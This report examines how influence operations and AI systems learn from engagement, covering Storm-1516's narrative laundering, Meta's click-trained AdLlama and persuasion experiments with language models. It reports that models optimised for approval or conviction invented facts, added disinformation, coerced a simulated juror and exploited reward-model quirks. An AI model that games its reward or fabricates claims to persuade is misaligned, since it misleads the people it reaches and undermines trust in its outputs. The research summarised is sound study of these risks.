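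Fake engagement also makes genuine feedback harder to find. In the example, 20 of the dull post's first 22 replies came from the operator's own accounts. The operator could subtract them and see that the post had failed, but a client looking at the public count would think it had succeeded. Contractors therefore have reason to buy fake reactions both to fool the ranking system and to impress their clients.

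### Storm-1516 and the conversation about Zelensky

The Russian operation Storm-1516 depends less on fake crowds. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) report that it is an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an early description of the campaign, contrasts it with the agency's heavy investment in invented personalities. Storm-1516 pays influencers who already have an audience. Viginum, the French government's unit for detecting foreign interference, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks.

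The method is called narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering, and has three stages:

1. **Placement.** The operators invent a story and publish it somewhere, for example on a website that imitates a Western news outlet.
2. **Layering.** Paid influencers and friendly media repeat it, so the story seems to come from several more credible sources.
3. **Integration.** Real people who find the story believable share it without knowing where it came from.

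Warren and colleagues at Clemson University measured how this affected public conversation. They studied 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024, each claiming that Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti sports car or Cartier jewellery.

These details made the stories easy to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and the Zelenskys together before, and it is hard to discuss that story without mentioning Cartier. For each story, the researchers counted how many X posts mentioning the couple also contained its keywords. They compared the four weeks before the story appeared with the week it came out and the four weeks after. They did the same for Google searches.

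To test whether the stories added to talk of corruption or merely replaced other accusations, they also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple. In a check against human judgements of 299 posts, 87% of the model's accusation labels were correct, but it found only 58% of the accusations that people found.

| Measure | Before the story | First week |
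|---|---|---|
| X posts about the couple that contained the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.5% |
| X posts about the couple that accused or implied corruption | 10% | About 17% |
| Google searches about Zelensky that concerned the story | Almost none | Over 5% |

The share of posts with the keywords rose for all 11 stories, and for some it reached 10% or 20%. X averaged about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.5% of a typical week's posts would be around 39,000. In an interview in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill rounded the 7.5% to 8% and said any marketing company would celebrate it.

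The rise in accusations of corruption suggests that the stories mostly added new accusations, since the total would have stayed near 10% if they had only replaced others. But coincidence could explain this result more easily than the keyword counts. A real corruption scandal in the same week could have raised the total, whereas it is hard to think of another reason for people to start connecting Zelensky with a Bugatti.

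The 7.5% is a share of posts about one couple on one platform, including the paid influencers' own posts and posts that debunked or mocked the stories. The study didn't measure how many people believed the stories. The Google searches are good evidence that the stories made people curious, but someone searching for "Zelensky Bugatti" may have been checking whether the story was true. The researchers believe their keywords missed some posts, particularly in other languages, so the real share was probably higher.

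The effect also faded quickly. In the second week, the keywords appeared in 1% of posts, a fall of nearly 90%. Searches fell more slowly, to 2.5% in the second week and just under 1% in the third. A story that shrinks this fast isn't spreading well by itself, so the operators have to keep supplying new ones. These 11 stories came out every seven weeks on average.

Warren and colleagues argue that the operation can succeed without changing anybody's mind. Politicians pay attention to what their supporters discuss, and may mistake a prominent topic for a widely held opinion. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated one of the stories. Such a story can therefore reach a powerful politician, but the Clemson study did not test whether any of the 11 stories affected a government's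 decisions.

The study also can't show whether the operators learned from their results. They may have written eleven versions of the same accusation because the first few did well, but somebody could just as easily have ordered a series about corruption from the start. Internal records would help settle this. Without them, researchers could check whether each new story resembled the most successful earlier stories more than the least successful ones.

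Some changes in Storm-1516's methods look like responses to enforcement. gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* reports that the group's videos imitated a South African broadcaster, a British tabloid and a French journal in April 2025. In May, the group used the Daily Mail's name without copying the newspaper's branding, probably to avoid a copyright complaint. Storm-1516 may not always need to be so careful. Meduza reports that the account that had spread the most Storm-1516 stories, with more than 630,000 followers, was banned by X after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored a week later.

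The operation's largest change has been its shift toward targeting France and Germany. Huet and colleagues counted 34 false claims about the two countries between January 2025 and February 2026, with 274 million views on X. They attribute the shift to the countries' growing importance to Ukraine after the United States cut nearly all its financial support. Engagement data could help the operators choose between a story about a yacht and one about a vineyard, but they probably chose to attack the French president and the German chancellor because of Russia's war aims.

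## How can a language model learn from engagement?

An operator who wants to learn from engagement has to look at the figures, guess why one post beat another and write something better. A language model can take over parts of this work in three ways. Suppose the residents' group uses one to write captions about the swimming pool:

- The group asks for twenty captions, tests them and keeps the winner. The model has no access to the results, so its next twenty captions will be no better on average.
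- The group pastes the results into its next request. The model can now build on the captions that did well, but it returns to its old style as soon as somebody leaves the results out.
- A program uses the results to adjust the model's parameters. The model then writes differently for everyone, even when the prompt contains no results.

In evolutionary terms, a language model that writes messages without engagement results produces blind mutations. Including results in the prompt makes the mutations better informed, while training on results permanently changes which mutations the model tends to produce. Companies often combine these methods.

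### Writing variants without feedback

Meta trained the first version of its tool for writing advertisements, released in November 2023, without clicks or other feedback (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). An advertiser enters a text, a language model suggests rewrites, and the advertiser picks up to five versions of the ad to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The model learned to imitate a larger model's rewrites of existing ads, which made them shorter, for example, or turned them into questions.

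People can also apply selection to a model's instructions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) did this with written strategies for models that debate one another. Over 20 generations, the average strategy in one category grew from about 10 words to more than 200. According to the paper, models can drift towards a certain length when they rewrite a text repeatedly, so this growth may not mean that detailed strategies win debates. In the Price equation, that drift would belong to the copying term, not the selection term.

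### Putting results into the prompt

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe how Meta gives a model information about what worked. They first trained a small model, the ranker, on old A/B tests to predict which of two texts would get more engagement. They then took a text by a human writer and followed these steps:

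1. A language model writes five alternatives.
2. The ranker puts them in order.
3. The language model receives the ordered list, describes what the higher-ranked texts have in common, and writes five more.
4. The ranker orders all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer.

The approved texts then compete in a live test. Fresh results would take time to collect, so the prompt contains predictions based on past results, which are available immediately.

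More rounds of rewriting did not help. Lee and colleagues scored the rewritten texts with the ranker that had guided the rewriting and with another ranker trained on different experiments. The table shows the average scores as the approximate chance that a rewritten text would beat a first draft.

| Rounds of rewriting | According to the guiding ranker | According to the independent ranker |
|---|---|---|
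| 1 | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% |

After one round, both rankers scored the texts higher. By the third round, the independent ranker's score had lost more than half of that gain. The guiding ranker's score had hardly changed, because the model was increasingly fitting its texts to that ranker's quirks.

In the largest live test, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 promotional emails, 10 written by humans and 40 by the model. The best AI email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one, and the model wrote all six of the most-opened emails. In two smaller campaigns, the best AI message led by 46.7% and 36.2%.

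These leads are large, but the model had four times as many attempts as the human writers. If both groups of emails had been equally good, AI emails would still have taken the top six places about one time in four. The published counts imply that at most 20 of the 40 AI emails beat the average human one. The method seems to have produced a few excellent emails without making the typical email better. The test included no AI emails from ordinary prompting, so it can't show how much the ranked list contributed.

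The ranker was bad at picking the winner. The email it ranked first came 43rd out of 50, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. None of the AI emails in its top ten beat the best human one, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. Lee and colleagues therefore use the ranker to choose which emails to test and let real readers determine the winner.

### How Meta trained AdLlama on clicks

Jiang and colleagues went further and used clicks to train the model that writes the ads. They called the result AdLlama, after the Llama model they started from. The training had four steps:

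1. **Collecting pairs.** Advertisers could already run several texts of their own with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired texts from such ads, each with at least 2,000 views, and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.
2. **Training a reward model.** This model gives each text a score. The difference between two scores predicts which text will win, so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
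3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes ads and receives a reward for each one. A program then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded ads more likely.
4. **Stopping in time.** Further training kept raising the scores, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose an earlier version with the help of a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

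The formula for the reward includes two penalties:

reward = score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how much more likely the new model is to write this text than the original model was. The drift penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on ordinary ads and may give a very strange text an undeserved high score. The length penalty counteracts the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads. The numbers β and α set the strength of each penalty.

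Suppose β is 0.2 and α is 0.01. One ad scores 1.5, has a drift of 0.5 and contains 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its reward is 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.0. A second ad scores 1.8 but has a drift of 2.5, meaning the new model is about twelve times as likely as the original to write it. It contains 60 tokens, so its reward is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7. The program will therefore favour the first ad despite its lower score.

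The reward model predicted the winner of a new pair only 57% of the time. Some of its errors were unavoidable. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so the worse text often gets more clicks by luck. Meta's delivery system may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people. But even a weak predictor can be useful over many thousands of training examples.

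Meta then ran a ten-week trial from February to April 2024. It randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the latest version of the imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small.

Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. This gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could explain part of the gain even if the texts were no better. The trial compared two AI tools, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. It also measured only clicks on commercial ads, and not what anybody believed. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal.

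### How close companies are to a closed loop

AdLlama learned only once, from ads that people had written. In a closed loop, the results of its own ads would automatically have shaped its later ones.

The Chinese search company Baidu has come closer to closing the loop. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system for writing search ad descriptions, which has been running since late May 2026. One component predicts clicks and learns each day from the previous day's clicks. The loop would close completely if those clicks also retrained the writing model daily.

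Baidu trained the writing model on predicted clicks and on two checks by other models. The checks are whether the description contains useful knowledge and whether the advertiser's web page supports the description's claims. If a description fails, Baidu also puts the checker's explanation in the writing model's prompt and has it write a new description.

The descriptions passed the check for unsupported claims 87% of the time, compared with 73% under Baidu's previous system. The final revision raised the pass rate from 80% to 87% and lowered the predicted click rate only from 12.5% to 12.4%. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers, ad revenue rose by 0.74%.

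*NextAds* (2026) proposes a fully closed loop for video advertising, in which software would change an ad's opening, pace or tone between showings according to how viewers reacted.

### Moloch's Bargain

An operator without Meta's click data can train a model on a simulated audience, in which other language models play the readers. El and Zou (2025) used such audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* to study what happens when models compete for approval.

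They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 sources per task. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, who each chose one message and gave their reasons. The characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

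El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most characters chose and discards the other message. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting the characters' comments on both messages. Unlike the choice alone, the comments can show which parts of a message worked.

On new sources, the trained models beat the untrained ones in between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. These are the results for text feedback:

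| Share of messages containing | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

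The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative changes, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. The 188.6% is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts.

The summary also pairs gains and harms from different experiments. Its 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases in election disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. For sales, the gain and the harm both come from Llama, but from different training methods. Only the social media figures share the same model and training method.

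"Disinformation" here means a number that does not appear in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. The check can catch invented figures like this one, but it would also flag a true figure from another source and miss false claims without numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again in every case. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Some of the harms therefore depend on which audience the model is trained to please. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning itself.

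To see whether the gains carried over to real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. Participants favoured the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about real preferences from a simulated audience. But nobody bought anything, and El and Zou did not run this test for speeches or posts. The statistical test also treated the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

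### Can a simulated audience replace a real one?

Upworthy's headline tests provide a direct check because researchers know which headlines real readers clicked. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked models to pick the winner in each of 2,892 pairs of headlines.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
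| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks from earlier tests | 86.5% |

In one pair of headlines about Batman, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, while one asking why nobody called Batman crazy had 0.27%. Both untrained models picked the less-clicked headline. Qwen generally favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Qwen's size, beat every untrained model once it had learned from clicks. Data on real behaviour therefore mattered more than model size.

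The 86.5% is still inflated, because Jung and An used the pair with the clearest difference from each test. When the trained model had to choose among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it picked the winner 46% of the time. The benefit of training on behaviour also varied by setting. Training raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for likes on short videos, but for clicks on news, the trained model only matched an untrained one that had the reader's history. No text-only model did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

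Asking a model to play several invented people can make its predictions worse. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten such people with a single "generic reader" on 190 Upworthy tests that had clear winners. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline 42% of the time and the generic reader 62%. With a Gemini model, the figures were 39% and 55%. The panel did better in a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts.

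Simulations can also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to predict click rates for Upworthy headlines with and without questions. The reported figures imply that questions lowered the actual click rate by about 0.12 percentage points, but the model predicted a fall of 0.045 points. Adjusting its predictions with real data raised the estimated fall to as much as 0.08 points.

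Companies are now building simulated audiences from records of real behaviour. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that could screen designs before a live test. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on samples from 636 million reactions on a Chinese-language platform.

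Simulated audiences are particularly poor at reproducing resistance. Jung and An cite research in which simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. An operator who relied on such an audience would overestimate how well a message works on skeptical people.

### Gaming the reward

Any substitute for a real audience will overrate some texts, and searching for high scores tends to select them. If scores and measured click rates follow bell curves, the AdLlama reward model's 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. A text that scores three standard deviations above average would then have a click rate only about 0.66 standard deviations above average, which is still an improvement. The danger is greater when training produces texts unlike any in the reward model's data, because scores can then rise while quality falls. This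 probably happened with the repetitive ads.

A model can also learn to invent facts if its judge doesn't penalize invention. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose.

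Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could move a stubborn juror from 10% to 59%. After 100 training steps, it reached 96%, but it also invented more than six facts per trial, up from about one. Invention, distortion and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, and the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest.

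Some of these inventions may not have been deliberate, because training also made the models worse at recognising their own false claims. The researchers tried several remedies:

- Defining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training.
- Teaching the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at detection without making them much more honest.
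- Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but the models then learned to persuade the juror much less effectively.

The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, and it worked best when the models were first trained on honest examples from a stronger model. But the same model acted as the juror, penalised the tactics during training and counted them afterwards, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to use tactics that this model did not detect.

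A model that substitutes for a real audience is most reliable when it has been trained on the recent behaviour of a similar audience and scores only text similar to its training data. Even then, it is better at ruling out weak variants than at picking the best one. A second scoring model trained on different data can reveal early on that the language model is exploiting flaws in the first, but only a test on real people can show whether engagement has actually improved.

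### What limits the speed

Each cycle of these loops consists of writing, publishing, measuring and selecting. Language models shorten the writing from hours to seconds, and software can do the selecting almost as quickly. How much this speeds up the whole cycle depends on how long publishing and measuring take.

Suppose the residents' group wants to test ten captions with 43,000 views each, enough to tell a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. Its posts get 10,000 views an hour, while a large platform could supply a million. The times for human work are invented, and the automated version assumes nobody has to approve the captions.

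| Step | Group, by hand | Group, automated | Platform, by hand | Platform, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, publishing and selecting | 13 hours | 0.1 hours | 13 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Measuring | 43 hours | 43 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Whole cycle | 56 hours | 43 hours | 13.4 hours | 0.5 hours |

Automation makes the group's cycle only 1.3 times as fast, because the group spends most of its time waiting for views. The platform's cycle becomes about 25 times as fast. If the group instead uses its model to write a thousand captions, it will need about six months to collect enough views. Language models therefore speed up learning most for those who already have a very large audience.

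Publishing can also remain slow because people decide which messages go out. At Meta, advertisers choose which of AdLlama's texts to run, and human reviewers approved the emails in Lee and colleagues' tests. The people making these choices have a chance to stop a false or offensive message.

A reward model or simulated audience removes most of the wait, since software can score thousands of texts without showing them to anyone. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. An operator could run many simulated cycles between live tests, but each cycle gives the model another chance to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second round of rewriting was already worse than the first.

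Some measurements take time even with a huge audience. A half-hour test on a weekday misses the weekend audience. A click comes within seconds, but a purchase may take days, and a lasting change of opinion can only be measured in a later survey. *RELATE* (2026), which trains a model to write ads, names sparse and delayed feedback as a problem for this kind of training.

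## How persuasive can machine-written messages become?

A faster search for persuasive messages matters little if the best one is barely more persuasive than the first draft. Researchers use survey experiments to measure how much improvement is possible. People read a text by a language model, or talk to one, and then rate their agreement with a policy, usually from 0 to 100. An effect of 5 points means that their ratings were, on average, 5 points closer to the position the model argued for than the ratings of people who got no persuasive message.

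### A single message

A short message that is the same for every reader is the format closest to a post in a feed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive ones. They had 24 models write 720 messages about 10 US policies. Each of 25,982 Americans then read one of these messages, read one written by a human researcher, or gave an opinion without reading anything.

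A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and a tenfold increase in model size added only about 2.9 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters roughly matched the largest models of the time, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

Small models were less persuasive mainly because they sometimes wrote garbled text, strayed off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The best models made none of these mistakes, so larger models had little room to improve. The study estimated a maximum effect of about 12 points for models not trained to persuade.

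Searching among one model's drafts can still help if some are more persuasive than others. After allowing for the model and the issue, the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the best of ten would be about 5 points better than average. That is probably too optimistic for a modern model, because the spread includes the small models' failures. The best message would also be hard to identify, because each message had fewer than 40 readers, which was enough to estimate the spread across all 720 but far too few to tell which was best.

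Short machine-written messages can persuade people even on divisive subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages shifted views on an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

### A message tailored to its reader

A model can write a different message for every reader, which no human campaign could afford. So far, this tailoring has added little to persuasion. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 readers' details and could not distinguish the effect of its tailored messages from that of untailored ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage over a generic message.

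Those experiments might have missed a small benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that tested three kinds of personalisation in conversations. Some models received the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, while others were trained on such information together with age, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

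One well-known result seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation "a decisive factor", based on a debate experiment with 900 people, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. It reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without such information. These two figures express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a chance of 64.4%. The comparison both replaces the human with a model and adds personal information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

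Results in advertising are similar. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed people ads by a language model and by human experts side by side. When both had tailored their ads to a personality trait, 400 participants chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second experiment, the ads used general appeals, such as citing an authority or saying that a product was scarce, and 800 participants chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time. Participants were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose an ad when they correctly recognised it as AI-made, but they still preferred the model's ads overall.

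This doesn't prove that general appeals beat personal ones. The first experiment tested text and the second added pictures, but neither compared a tailored ad with a general one. Asking people to choose the better of two ads also measures something closer to engagement than to persuasion, because nobody had to buy anything.

Tappin and colleagues had more success with targeting, but they already knew how each group had responded to the messages. A model given only a profile must predict what will work without that data. Tailoring may therefore become more useful to operators who have response data for each group, though they would need a large sample from every group they wanted to send different messages.

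### A conversation

Talking to a model persuades people more than reading one of its messages. The *Levers* experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a conversation persuasive.

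| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
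| Personal information | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. The difference in post-training raised persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was predicted to.

Choosing among replies is a search over variants. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a reward model trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The leading models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable benefit.

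Moral reframing, which worked in Feinberg and Willer's experiments, did worse here than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. The models did better by supplying information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### More claims, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that closely matched professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one. For open models, choosing the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

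False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". More likely, a model told to produce more facts makes false claims because it runs short of good ones.

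As with the simulated prosecutors, a search that rewards only persuasion will not remove such errors unless something penalises them. Readers may not penalise them. In later experiments, described below, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds moved voters more than traditional political advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature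 Asia, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

### Models against expert persuaders

Newer models are now more persuasive than both advertisements and skilled people, at least in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, conversations with four of them raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such advantage. The models may have improved, but they also wrote more than twice as much per conversation.

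*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made the most demanding comparison. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups of people. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, also had paid time to research the issues.

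| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. Normally, a model sent about 294 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

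Volume is therefore a good explanation of the lead, but we can't be sure that the number of claims matters more than length or speed, because the restriction reduced all three. Chen, Kalla and Le's results also complicate this explanation. Asking for facts and evidence made Claude more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 points to 11. Opinions also did not change more in conversations that used more sources and numbers.

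Models can also persuade people to act. In another experiment, a model and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that models raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour, so an operator who selects the messages that best change opinions may miss the ones that get people to sign or donate.

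Most of the change in opinion fades. When the researchers who tested the debaters contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models' effect on donations was also undetectable in a new test after about four and a half months.

### From a survey to a feed

Participants in these survey experiments agreed to read a message for pay, but in a feed they could scroll past it after half a second. They also saw no reply from the other side, whereas a campaign's post may appear just above its opponent's answer.

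For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Their informed guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. A post that people can ignore would probably keep less of its effect.

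Conversations face a greater obstacle, because people have to start them. When the same researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for talking to it, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. In a real campaign, a political group in Wisconsin texted more than a million voters through the company Convos and started just over 10,000 AI conversations, according to Deseret News (2026). In both cases, about 1% of the people contacted took part. In most such campaigns, a person writes the first text and the AI takes over only if the voter answers, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

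Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant and paid 3,160 Americans to use it, whereas a company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit anybody. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a neutral assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

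| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The true effect behind the 1-point change could be zero. The change was small partly because four in ten users in the first group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. But even among users who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. These arguments were brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

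Arguing more forcefully might have worked better, but users noticed even this mild version. They rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, a form of resistance that a single survey conversation can't measure.

The experiment tested a private assistant, not a public feed, so it can't show how much a post's effect would shrink. But it shows that people who are easy to persuade in a survey can be hard to persuade in ordinary use.

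### When small effects matter

A very small effect can decide a close vote. Suppose two million people vote in a referendum. One campaign gets half of them to see a 200-word post, and another texts everyone to offer a conversation with a chatbot. The *Levers* results imply effects of about 7 points for the post and 10 for a conversation, with about 40% of the conversation's effect remaining after a month.

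| | Post | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Effect in a survey | 7 points | 10 points |
| Share left after a month | 40% | 40% |
| Share that survives outside the survey | 14% | 100% |
| Votes gained | 3,920 | 800 |

The calculation assumes that a one-point change on the agreement scale wins one vote in every hundred, that a post's effect fades at the same rate as a conversation's, and that the other side does nothing. It does not reduce the conversation's effect, because these voters chose to reply. If all 3,920 voters would otherwise have voted the other way, the post could overturn a lead of up to 7,840 votes, or about 0.4% of the total.

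The post's estimated gain ranges from 280 votes, using the experts' lowest guess of 1%, to 16,800, using their highest of 60%. The effect would probably be much smaller for a presidential candidate, since voters already have firm opinions.

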